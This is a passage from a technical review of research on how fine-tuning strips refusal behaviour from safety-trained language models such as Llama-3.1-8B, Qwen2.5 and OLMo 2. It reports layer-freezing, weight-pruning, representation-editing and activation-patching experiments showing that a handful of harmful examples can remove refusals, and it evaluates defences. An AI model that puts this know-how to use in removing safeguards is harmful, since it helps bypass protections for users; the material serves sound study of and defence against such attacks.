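Fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals in six models even when their lower layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on the same 100 examples. The refusal rate again fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the other five models, they froze the lowest 16 to 40 layers, and no model refused more than 3% of the prompts. They set each boundary near the transition depth, the depth at which the original model's hidden state can restore at least half of the recoverable refusals. Upstream change at these boundaries is therefore sufficient but not necessary for losing refusal.

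When layers 0 to 17 are frozen, layer 18 receives the same input as before fine-tuning, but any changes to layer 18 alter the input to layers 19 to 31. Training only the last layer avoids this complication because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after it.

| Model | Refusal, only the last layer changed | Unsafe answers, only the last layer changed | Unsafe answers, only the first layer changed |
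|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.70–0.85 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.06–0.11 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.69–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.07–0.10 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.39–0.56 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.66–0.73 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.18–0.55 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01–0.24 |

In four of the models, fine-tuning only the last layer removed nearly all explicit refusals, so the damage doesn't have to start early in the network. But in all six models, fine-tuning only the first layer led to more unsafe answers than fine-tuning only the last. The difference was clearest in Qwen, which stopped using refusal phrases but gave almost no harmful answers when only its last layer was fine-tuned.

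The answers themselves help explain the gap. Lee and colleagues pooled 1,800 answers from the models whose lower layers they had frozen up to the transition depth. Of these, 30% contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7% when all layers could change. Two thirds of these safe answers included a legal or ethical warning. For instance, one Llama model repeated a request for a program that steals company data and added that this was illegal and unethical. The lower layers probably still supplied information about harm, which the changed upper layers no longer turned into a standard refusal.

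The OLMo 2 models refused far more prompts after fine-tuning changed only layers near the output than after it changed only layers near the input. The 13B model still refused 71 to 78% of the prompts when only the last two layers could change, but 3% or less when only the first two could. Lee and colleagues conclude that, in these models, the position of the frozen layers matters, not just their number.

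#### Smaller amounts of harmful data

With fewer harmful examples, the lower layers matter more. Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of training, using few enough harmful examples that freezing layers might help. The restricted runs trained only the bottom layers or only the top layers of the network, with the same number in each case (14 for Llama).

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, all layers changed | Only lower layers | Only upper layers |
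|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.91–0.96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.33–0.60 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.85–0.93 |

In Llama, fine-tuning on five harmful examples removed most refusals when only the lower layers could change, but had no measurable effect on refusal when only the upper layers could. With five examples, upstream change was therefore sufficient for most of the loss and, as far as these runs show, necessary for it. OLMo 2 7B shows the same pattern. The difference between lower and upper layers is smaller in Tulu and Qwen, where training the upper layers alone also removed many refusals. In Yi, training only the lower or only the upper layers removed few refusals, although training all the layers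 removed many. OLMo 2 13B is missing because fine-tuning on five or ten examples did not break its refusals even with no layers frozen.

In Llama, freezing layers 0 to 17 still preserved refusal after training with ten harmful examples, but the protection had failed by 25. When five of 100 training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, the model with frozen layers refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts and still learned its new task, while unrestricted training on the same data left refusal at 10% or less. With 15 harmful examples in the mixture, refusal fell to 8 to 14% despite the freeze. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of freezing only as a guard against accidental contamination of training data.

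The change with dose suggests that training causes damage more easily through the lower layers, and that the upper layers become the main source of damage when training is stronger. But these runs kept some layers fixed, so they show only where damage can arise, which may differ from where it arises when every layer is trained.

### Freezing individual weights

An earlier experiment froze single weights across the whole network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, first looked for the weights on which refusal depends in Llama-2 7B chat. They gave each weight $W_{ij}$ the score

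$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The score estimates how much the loss would change if they set the weight to zero. They then removed weights that scored high for refusal but not for general tasks. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 in the original model.

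Even if refusal depends on so few weights, freezing them may not preserve it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the others on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. With 10 examples, freezing 67% of the model's weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the rate stayed at 94% when they froze up to 48% of the weights, and fell only to 89% when they froze 67%. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so these rates may overstate the harm.

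Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Drift in the inputs to the frozen weights could also explain the same data. Those weights may have performed the same computation as before, but on activations that no longer triggered a refusal.

The experiment can't separate the two, and it also allows a third possibility. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of each matrix, so even in the strictest condition about 30% of the entries in every row could change. No attention head or MLP neuron was completely frozen. In the earlier example of a linear reader, a change in $w$ of length 0.08 was enough to lower the score by 4 when the activation had length 50. If the activation is spread evenly over its entries and training can adjust only 30% of them, the necessary length rises to

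$$\frac{4}{50\sqrt{0.3}} \approx 0.15.$$

This is less than twice the original figure. The frozen entries are probably more influential than average, which would make the true figure higher, but fine-tuning can still change what a reader computes substantially when most of its weights are frozen.

### The "safety layers" experiments

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze a block of complete layers in the middle of the network. Their method for choosing the block starts from activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer $k$, they averaged the difference

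$$\angle\big(v^k_{\text{normal}}, v^k_{\text{malicious}}\big) - \angle\big(v^k_{\text{normal}}, v^k_{\text{normal}'}\big),$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two activations and the prime marks a second normal request. In the first few layers, the difference was close to zero, so malicious requests looked no more different from normal ones than normal requests looked from each other. It then grew quickly in the middle layers and levelled off.

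To find the exact boundaries of the safety layers, they multiplied the weights in different ranges of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted refusals on 721 harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding verbs. They identified the range with the largest effect on refusals as the safety layers. In Llama-2 7B chat, for example, multiplying the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised refusals from 169 to 297.

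Scaling layer 5 as well reduced the number of refusals by 108, to 189. Li and colleagues infer that layer 5 contributes little to safety and that scaling it dilutes the influence of the layers that do. Another reading is that a modest change in one early layer can have a large effect on refusal, even though nobody trained that layer to cause it. The two scaled models have identical weights in layers 6 to 31, so the lost refusals must come entirely from the different input that layer 5 supplied. However, these were refusals of harmless prompts, which may be easier to remove than refusals of harmful ones.

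#### Ordinary training data

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 1,000 harmless examples from a dataset of financial and general conversations. They measured the harmful rate, the share of 520 AdvBench requests that a model answered.

| Model (safety layers) | Before training | All layers changed | Safety layers frozen | Later layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
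| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (6–12) | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 37.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (6–14) | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 2B (6–11) | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 19.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (11–15) | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 34.0% |

The runs with the later layers frozen matter most for the drift explanation. Layers 13 to 31 of Llama-3 kept their original weights, yet the harmful rate rose to 37.3%, compared with 44.4% for unrestricted training. The other three models also lost about as much refusal as they did when every layer could change. The training data contained no harmful requests, so the loss did not reward complying with them. Upstream changes can therefore cause most of the loss of refusal from ordinary fine-tuning too, at least at these layer boundaries.

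In the runs that froze Llama-3's safety layers (6 to 12), layers 0 to 5 were free to change and could have sent drifted activations into the frozen layers. The harmful rate still rose only from 5.8% to 9.6%, so drift from the lowest layers did little harm here. Most of the damage in the runs that froze the later layers must therefore have depended on changes within layers 6 to 12.

Where the refusal circuitry begins determines whether that damage counts as drift or as damage to the circuitry. If layers 6 to 12 only recognize harmful requests and later layers turn this information into a refusal, the later circuitry stayed intact but received bad input. If recognition is part of the circuitry, fine-tuning changed the circuitry itself. Li and colleagues say the middle layers detect malicious intent, but their method measures how strongly a layer affects refusal, not whether it recognizes harmful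 requests or produces the refusal.

Freezing the earlier layers made the problem worse in the two Llama models, possibly because the remaining layers had to change more to fit the data, as happened in Lee and colleagues' restricted runs.

Li and colleagues also tested whether freezing scattered weights would work as well as freezing the safety layers. They froze the same share of weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. After the same ordinary training, the harmful rate in Llama-3 was 43.7%, almost the same as with no freezing. Freezing a complete block of layers worked better, perhaps because the block still computes exactly the same function of its input.

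#### Whether the lowest layers belong to the refusal circuitry

The same question about boundaries applies to Lee and colleagues' one-layer runs. If layer 0 of Llama performs an essential part of refusal, changing it damages the refusal circuitry, and the run is a poor example of intact circuitry receiving bad input.

Li and colleagues offer two observations against this idea. Angles between activations in the first few layers showed no sign of malicious content, and attention in those layers concentrated on words such as "how" and "the". But they measured the angles only at the last token. A head or neuron in layer 0 could respond to a dangerous word at that word's position, and a head in layer 10 could carry the signal to the end of the prompt. Lee and colleagues' word-count control showed that word-level information is useful for this purpose.

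If the refusal circuitry only turns signs of harm into a refusal, a detector for dangerous words is upstream of it, but researchers could reasonably count the detector as part of the circuitry. Either way, layers 1 to 31 were identical to those in the original model and still failed to produce refusals.

Two measurements would make the result easier to interpret. A probe on the changed layer's output could show whether it still carries information about harmful words. Replacing the trained change with a random one of equal size would show whether the later layers fail under any disturbance or only under one trained to make them fail.

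### Testing the safety layers with harmful data

Lee and colleagues retested the blocks that Li and colleagues had published, using the same four models and full fine-tuning, but trained only on 100 harmful examples. With the safety layers frozen, refusal still fell from at least 0.93 before training to between 0.00 and 0.19. Freezing a block of the same width higher in the network preserved about as much refusal. Freezing the safety layers helped slightly in Gemma 2B, where refusal was 0.12 to 0.19 with the freeze and 0.01 to 0.09 without it. In Llama-2, freezing the higher block preserved slightly more refusals than freezing the published one.

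The retest looks like a contradiction of the original study, especially as Lee and colleagues describe that study as using only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. In fact, Li and colleagues also tested mixtures of 1,000 ordinary examples with 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones:

| Model | Freezing | Harmful rate with 50 harmful examples | With 100 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | None | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
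| Llama-2-7b-chat | Safety layers | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | Safety layers | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

In their own experiments, the protection weakened as the amount of harmful data increased. With 200 harmful examples, both models answered more than two thirds of the harmful requests, even with some layers frozen.

The studies' results still differ at 100 harmful examples. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 answered about a quarter of the harmful requests, while Lee and colleagues' version explicitly refused at most 10%. Li and colleagues included ten times as many ordinary examples alongside the harmful ones, and the studies also used different training settings and scoring rules. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

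The difference between drift that is a side effect of training and drift that training rewards could plausibly explain the overall pattern. Only harmful examples reward compliance directly, and their gradient reaches every layer that isn't frozen. When the middle layers are frozen, training can either change their input or override their output.

The retest doesn't show which of these happened, because layers on both sides of the block were free to change. Lee and colleagues' other runs show that training the layers on either side can remove refusal in at least some models. To find out what happened in Llama-3, researchers could repeat the retest with only layers 0 to 5 free, then with only layers 13 to 31 free. Running the first version on ordinary data would also directly test side-effect drift from the lowest layers, because later layers couldn't change as they could in Li and colleagues'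 experiment.

### Losing refusal without changing the model's weights

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) edits hidden states instead of weights. *RefusalGuard* gives the usual form of the edit as

$$\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$ and $W$ are matrices with only a few rows and $b$ is a short vector. Suppose that the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length one. The edit then replaces the activation's coordinates along those rows with $Wh + b$ and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone.

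In the special case where training makes $W$ equal to $R$, the formula reduces to $\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}b$, which adds the same vector at every position the method edits, whatever the prompt. In general, the edit depends on the prompt, so ReFT can shift activations on harmful prompts without shifting those on benign prompts by the same amount.

In *RefusalGuard*'s ten-example experiment, both ReFT and LoRA weakened refusal. ReFT leaves the model's own layers unchanged, so either those layers failed on altered activations or later ReFT edits overrode their output.

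The edits are still trained components, and they affect later layers in the same way as a change in the preceding layer would. Training on the harmful examples also favored edits that led to compliance. ReFT is therefore closely related to Lee and colleagues' runs on a few layers, and it supports the same conclusion about what upstream change can do.

Developers often approximate activations to make a model run more efficiently, for example by rounding them to fewer bits or setting small values to zero. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) tested seven such techniques on ten safety-trained models and found that they consistently weakened safety. This happened without training on harmful examples, which suggests that refusal can be sensitive to disturbances that were not optimized to weaken it.

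Approximation usually affects many layers at once, including those that produce the refusal. Altering an activation inside a late layer introduces an error into that layer's computation and also changes the input to whatever comes next. Researchers could isolate the effect of upstream changes by approximating activations only below a chosen layer and running the rest of the network at full precision.

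## Exchanging hidden states between the original and the fine-tuned model

To find which layers caused the loss of refusal in a finished fine-tune, researchers run the fine-tuned and original models side by side and copy hidden states from one into the other. This method is called state patching or activation patching. Freezing layers doesn't identify the layers responsible in a finished fine-tune, but it does show how training can remove refusal when part of the network is held fixed.

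### How a patch works

Lee and colleagues exchange the entire residual stream at one layer. To insert the original model's state into the fine-tuned model at layer $\ell$, they follow four steps:

1. They run both models on the same harmful prompt and record the original model's output from layer $\ell$ at every token position.
2. They overwrite the fine-tuned model's output from layer $\ell$ with this record, and the fine-tuned model's later layers continue from there.
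3. They take the most probable next token from the patched model and append it to the text that both models receive.
4. They copy the original model's layer-$\ell$ state for the new token as well, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answer is complete.

The last step matters because a refusal takes many tokens. If researchers patched only the prompt, the fine-tuned lower layers would process every new token of the answer, and an answer that began as a refusal could still turn into compliance.

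The patch replaces the state at every position, so nothing the fine-tuned model computed up to layer $\ell$ reaches its later layers. The patched model therefore gives the same output as a hybrid with the original layers up to $\ell$ and the fine-tuned layers above. For a LoRA fine-tune, patching at layer 15 is equivalent to removing the adapters from layers 0 to 15.

In the earlier notation, $f$ is the part of the network up to the patched layer, $g$ is the rest, and a prime marks the fine-tuned version. The two directions of patching test different claims:

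| Lower layers | Upper layers | Output | What the patch tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fine-tuned | $g'(f(x))$ | Whether the changed upper layers can still refuse |
| Fine-tuned | Original | $g(f'(x))$ | Whether altered input alone stops refusal |

### Abrupt recovery at the transition depth

Lee and colleagues inserted original states into three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained on 100 harmful examples with no layers frozen. Recovery depended sharply on the layer:

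| Layer patched (of 0–31) | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 12 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 15 | 0.77–0.91 |
| 18 | 0.90–0.93 |
| 30 | 0.92–0.96 |

The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer at which patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer does. It was layer 15 in all three runs, and thresholds of a quarter and three quarters gave the same result.

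A hybrid with layers 0 to 15 from the original model and layers 16 to 31 from the fine-tuned model refused almost as often as the original. The upper layers kept all their changes from fine-tuning on harmful examples, so those changes alone did not remove refusal. With the network divided after layer 15, most of the loss of refusal required drift in the activations coming from the lower layers.

Lee and colleagues caution that drift may have interacted with changes in the upper layers, so drift alone may still not have been enough to cause the damage. They also point out that patching a single layer gives only an upper bound on where the damage occurred. A patch at layer 15 undoes every change from layer 0 to layer 15, so it doesn't show which of those changes mattered.

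The abruptness may partly come from counting refusals, since a threshold can turn a gradual rise in the refusal score into a jump.

In separate runs on six models, the average transition depth after 100 harmful examples ranged from 47% of the way through the network in Tulu to 81% in Yi. It was shallower in every model at the smallest dose that removed refusal. For Llama, it averaged layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after 100. So after light training, the original state at layer 12 was usually enough to restore refusal, but after heavier training the changes above that layer could block it. This fits the results from freezing layers, where the upper layers did little harm at low doses. The depths are approximate because these runs tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart.

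The size of the weight changes did not reliably indicate the transition depth. Between 50 and 100 examples, the bulk of the update moved to deeper layers in all four models where this was measured, but the average transition depth stayed the same.

#### Whether the patch carries a finished refusal

A patch could restore refusal for an uninteresting reason. If the original model has already settled on refusing by layer $\ell$, the fine-tuned layers above only need to put that decision into words. To examine this, Lee and colleagues took the inserted state from a different prompt and compared the results in Llama:

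| Layer patched | State from the same prompt | State from another harmful prompt | State from a benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.15–0.75 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 18 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.00–0.07 |
| 23 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 27 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.00 |

The results with the benign source show that not just any foreign state makes the model refuse. At layer 27, the state from an unrelated harmful prompt worked as well as the correct one, so by that depth the state probably contains a general refusal that the last four layers only turn into output. At layer 18, the unrelated state worked about half as well as the correct one. The layers above 18 apparently still combine the state with details of the request, so recovery at layer 18 is better evidence than recovery at layer 27 that the fine-tuned upper layers can carry out part of refusal.

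Models also differ in how much of the refusal circuitry lies above the transition depth. Ablations in four original models showed that the last layer to write the refusal direction is above the transition depth in two and below it in the other two.

### How freezing moves the transition

Lee and colleagues then patched Llama models that they had fine-tuned with some lower layers frozen. Refusal had vanished in these models too, but the transition depth changed:

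| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or deeper |

Part of this shift is unavoidable. Frozen layers are identical in both models, so patching them changes nothing, and the transition must occur above the frozen block, though freezing doesn't determine how far above. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, training could have damaged layer 18, yet inserting the original state at layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost no refusals. Fine-tuned layers 25 to 31 blocked refusal even when they received the exact input they would have received in the original model.

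Harmful fine-tuning therefore removed refusal from the same model in two ways. Without restrictions, it depended on changes at or below layer 15. When those layers could not change, it altered the last few layers enough to override a good input. The average update to each trainable weight matrix also grew, to as much as 1.57 times its size in unrestricted training.

Llama showed the largest shift. The transition lay nine layers above the frozen block in Qwen and two to four layers above it in the remaining four models. The researchers conclude that patching can identify a layer from which refusal is recoverable, but that protecting this layer may not help a defender.

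### Fine-tuned states in the original model

Inserting fine-tuned states into the original model tests whether altered input is enough to stop refusal, because every layer above the point of insertion has its original weights. Lee and colleagues took the states from models they had fine-tuned with the lower layers frozen. The table lists the layers at or below the point of insertion that fine-tuning had changed.

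| Model | Changed layers | Original layers above | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18–28 | 29–31 | 0.00 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 | 17–31 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16–17 | 18–31 | 0.28–0.47 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16–18 | 19–31 | 0.12–0.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 | 18–31 | 0.97–1.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17–18 | 19–31 | 0.53–0.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17–19 | 20–31 | 0.10–0.35 |

Without a patch, the original Llama refused 93 to 95% of these prompts, and the other two models refused all of them. In Tulu, the output of three changed layers was enough to stop most refusals, even though the thirteen layers above them were unchanged.

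These runs also avoid a weakness of the experiments that trained only the lowest layers, where training could produce inputs that made the frozen upper layers fail. Here, all the layers above the frozen block, including Tulu's layers 16 to 31, changed together during training. The changes in layers 16 to 18 still made the original versions of layers 19 to 31 fail.

The Llama result is weaker because only three original layers remained, and the state that late in the model may already contain the decision to comply. As a control, the researchers inserted states from a Llama model fine-tuned on benign data with the same adapter rank and schedule. Refusal stayed at 0.78 to 0.85 at layer 28, so inserting another model's activations does not by itself eliminate refusal. At the last layer, where a patch reproduces the donor model's own answers, refusal was 0.70 to 0.80, so some of the drop in the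 control probably comes from the benign model's own weakened refusal rather than from the patching.

All the harmful donor models had frozen lower layers, so the reverse patches, which put fine-tuned states into the original model, show only what drift can do in a restricted fine-tune. For the unrestricted models, the only evidence comes from the other direction, where patching in the original model's states restored refusal.

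### Restoring one direction instead of the whole state

A full patch replaces thousands of dimensions. If harmful fine-tuning only weakened the signal along the refusal direction, restoring that one direction should work almost as well.

Lee and colleagues added the original model's refusal direction back to the fine-tuned model's residual stream, trying several ranges of layers, four strengths and two ways of adding it. On Llama, the best combination raised refusal to only 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the original model. On Qwen, one combination reached 0.98, but the model also refused 66% of plainly benign prompts, none of which the original refused.

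They also asked how much of a successful patch a single direction could reproduce, even if it was not the refusal direction. At a given layer, let each column of $D$ be the original state minus the fine-tuned state on one harmful prompt. The first left singular vector $u_1$ is the direction that accounts for most of the squared length of these differences. They then split the patch into two parts,

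$$D = u_1u_1^{\top}D + \big(D - u_1u_1^{\top}D\big),$$

and added back each part separately:

| Fine-tuned model | Layer | Full patch | Along $u_1$ only | Everything except $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adapters on attention and MLP | 18 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama, adapters on attention and MLP | 26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Llama, adapters on attention only | 22 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
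| Llama, adapters on attention only | 26 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 17 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In OLMo 2 13B, one direction accounted for nearly all of the effect. The researchers did not subtract the average before finding $u_1$, so if fine-tuning had shifted the hidden states of all harmful prompts by roughly the same vector, $u_1$ would point along that vector. The OLMo result therefore resembles the uniform shift in the earlier worked example, although the size of the correction could still vary between prompts.

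The results were different for Llama. At layer 26 of the model with more adapters, restoring the largest component of the drift had almost no effect, while restoring the rest brought back most refusals. In the attention-only model, restoring either part alone had little effect, but restoring both brought back more than 90% of refusals. A threshold would produce this pattern if each part raised the refusal score but neither raised it enough to reach the threshold alone.

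Measurements along the refusal direction can miss drift that matters. In Llama and Yi, much of that drift lay outside any single direction the researchers tried. They examined only four fine-tunes this way, so it is unclear how common the OLMo pattern is.

#### A case where the old direction helped

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, had more success with the original direction after benign fine-tuning. In one experiment, they edited the matrices that write to the residual stream at layer 13 of a medical version of Llama-2 7B chat. The edit replaces each matrix $W$ with

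$$W' = W + \alpha\, r_0r_0^{\top}W,$$

where $r_0$ is the original refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. It amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along $r_0$.

An automated search for adversarial suffixes succeeded against the medical model 31% of the time before the edit and 4% of the time after it. The same edit with a direction re-estimated from the medical model reduced the rate only to 25%, so the original direction was still useful after fine-tuning, and more useful than the re-estimated one.

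But the medical model had not lost ordinary refusal, since it refused all 100 plain AdvBench requests in the test before the edit. Amplifying a refusal signal that is still present is easier than replacing one that harmful fine-tuning has suppressed. This may explain why Lee and colleagues had much less success on Llama-3.1, although the models and methods also differed.

### The case for damage in the last layers

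Guo and colleagues propose a rival explanation for why fine-tuned models stop refusing harmful requests. They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and that safety training mainly teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. On this view, benign fine-tuning leaves the representations in place but disrupts the routing in the last layers.

Their main experiments on the model's internals started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained further on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with explicit refusals. Full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples then raised its attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%.

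#### Curvature near the output

For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts paired with refusals. This eigenvalue measures curvature in the most sensitive direction.

Safety training had lowered the curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After benign fine-tuning, it fell further in the middle layers but rose near the output. In the matrix through which the last MLP writes to the residual stream, the curvature grew by a factor of 11.2. For science questions paired with correct answers, it grew by a factor of only 1.2 in the same matrix.

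The researchers interpret this as a sign that the routing to refusal has become fragile. But the growth could also be a result of lost refusal. Suppose that the model refuses with probability $p = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is its refusal score. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s} = 1 - p,$$

and the Fisher matrix contains the square of this factor. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared factor rises from 0.0001 to 0.25. A model that has stopped refusing will tend to have larger gradients on refusal examples wherever the damage arose. This does not account for the falling curvature in the middle layers, so the pattern across layers still calls for an explanation.

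The drop in curvature after safety training is less surprising. Guo and colleagues took the 100 test examples from the data they had used to train the model to refuse, and successful training leaves small gradients on the training examples.

They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flatter solutions. With this method, fine-tuning the standard Instruct models on 100 examples led to an attack success rate of 63.3% instead of 75.4% in Llama and 32.7% instead of 63.6% in Qwen. This gives the curvature account some support, but the method also preserved more general ability, so it may have limited damage throughout the network.

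#### Refusal and compliance signals

To follow the decision through the layers, the researchers used the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate state, as if the network ended there. They then compared the scores of typical opening words for refusals and compliant answers:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}.$$

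Here $z_{\ell,t}$ is the score of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $R$ and $C$ are the sets of refusal and compliance tokens. A positive margin $m_\ell$ means that refusal scores higher than compliance.

In the safety-trained model, the refusal signal overtook the compliance signal in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher, so refusal never exceeded it. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not erase the refusal signal, but weaker evidence that the damage was confined to the last layer, because the compliance signal was already changing before that layer.

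#### What the final-layer patch measures

Guo and colleagues then exchanged states between the two models. They patched only the position that produces the first token of the answer and measured how much of the difference in the final margin the patch transferred:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{recipient}}}{m^{\text{donor}} - m^{\text{recipient}}}.$$

The terms on the right are the final margins of the patched model, the unpatched recipient and the donor. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) exchanges states between a base model and a preference-tuned one, and similarly uses a continuous score, the difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers. Such scores can show gradual recovery that a count of refusals would miss.

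The effect of the patches increased with depth and was largest at the last layer. Inserting the safety-trained model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse patch made the safety-trained model's margin negative. The researchers conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion does not follow from the final-layer patch. The token scores depend on the final state $h_L$ only through

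$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. If the two models have the same normalization and output matrix, inserting the donor's $h_L$ reproduces the donor's scores exactly. The effect is then 100%, whichever layer fine-tuning damaged. Suppose that fine-tuning changed only layer 3 and that this distorted the input to every later layer. A final-layer patch would still restore the entire margin, because it replaces the end result of the distortion.

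Full fine-tuning can also change the normalization and $W_U$, which probably explains why the effect was slightly below 100%. The 96.9% effect shows that most of the lost margin arose before the final normalization, but it does not identify the last of the 32 layers as the source. The reverse patch has the same limitation.

The rise in effect with depth is more informative, but patching only one position complicates its interpretation. At the start of the network, that position holds only a template token, which is the same for every prompt. Attention adds information about the request in later layers. An early patch at that position can restore very little even if the damage is early, because later layers still attend to the fine-tuned model's states at all the other positions.

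For example, suppose damage in layer 3 distorts the representation of a dangerous word, and an attention head in layer 14 copies this representation to the last position. Patching the last position at layer 10 would have no effect, but patching it after layer 14 would restore the signal, so the damage would appear to be in layer 14. Patching every position, as Lee and colleagues do, would restore the signal from layer 3 onwards.

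Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look critical in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from upstream, even if the ability resides elsewhere. They instead leave the input unchanged and transfer the weights of individual components between two models. When they applied this method to instruction following, the most likely sources of the ability were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed their signals. A corresponding test here would put the safety-trained model's last layer into the fine-tuned model. If damage to the last layer were the main cause, refusal should return even though that layer's input still came from the other fine-tuned layers.

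#### How easily refusal returns

Guo and colleagues also cite the ease of repair as support for their account. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. In a model with less initial safety training, it lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

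The prefix adds no knowledge about safety, so the fine-tuned model must still be able to continue a refusal. But its ability to do so does not distinguish damaged routing in the last layers from drift that keeps an intact circuit below its threshold, because a refusal prefix could push the model back over the threshold in either case.

### Different attacks damage different stages

An earlier study, *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), suggests there may be no single answer. It compared two attacks on Llama-2 7B chat, each with only ten training examples. One used harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, an identity-shifting attack, trained the model to adopt a new identity and begin its answers by introducing itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

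The researchers divided refusal into recognizing a harmful request, starting a refusal and completing it. They traced this process in the original model by patching hidden states between harmful prompts and harmless versions of them. Information about the harmful words reached the first template token after the request at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14, then turned into a refusal signal in later layers. This supports the concern about patching only the last position, since a patch there in an early layer would miss information that has not arrived yet.

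They then took the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model and used it as a frozen probe on the attacked models. After the harmful attack, the probe still worked well in the middle layers but much less well above layer 19. After the identity-shifting attack, it worked almost as well as in the original model at every depth.

The harmful attack also moved activations much further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, whereas identity shifting moved them about the same distance on both. Leong and colleagues conclude that the identity-shifting drift is perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances do not establish this, because a uniform shift along that direction would also move both groups equally.

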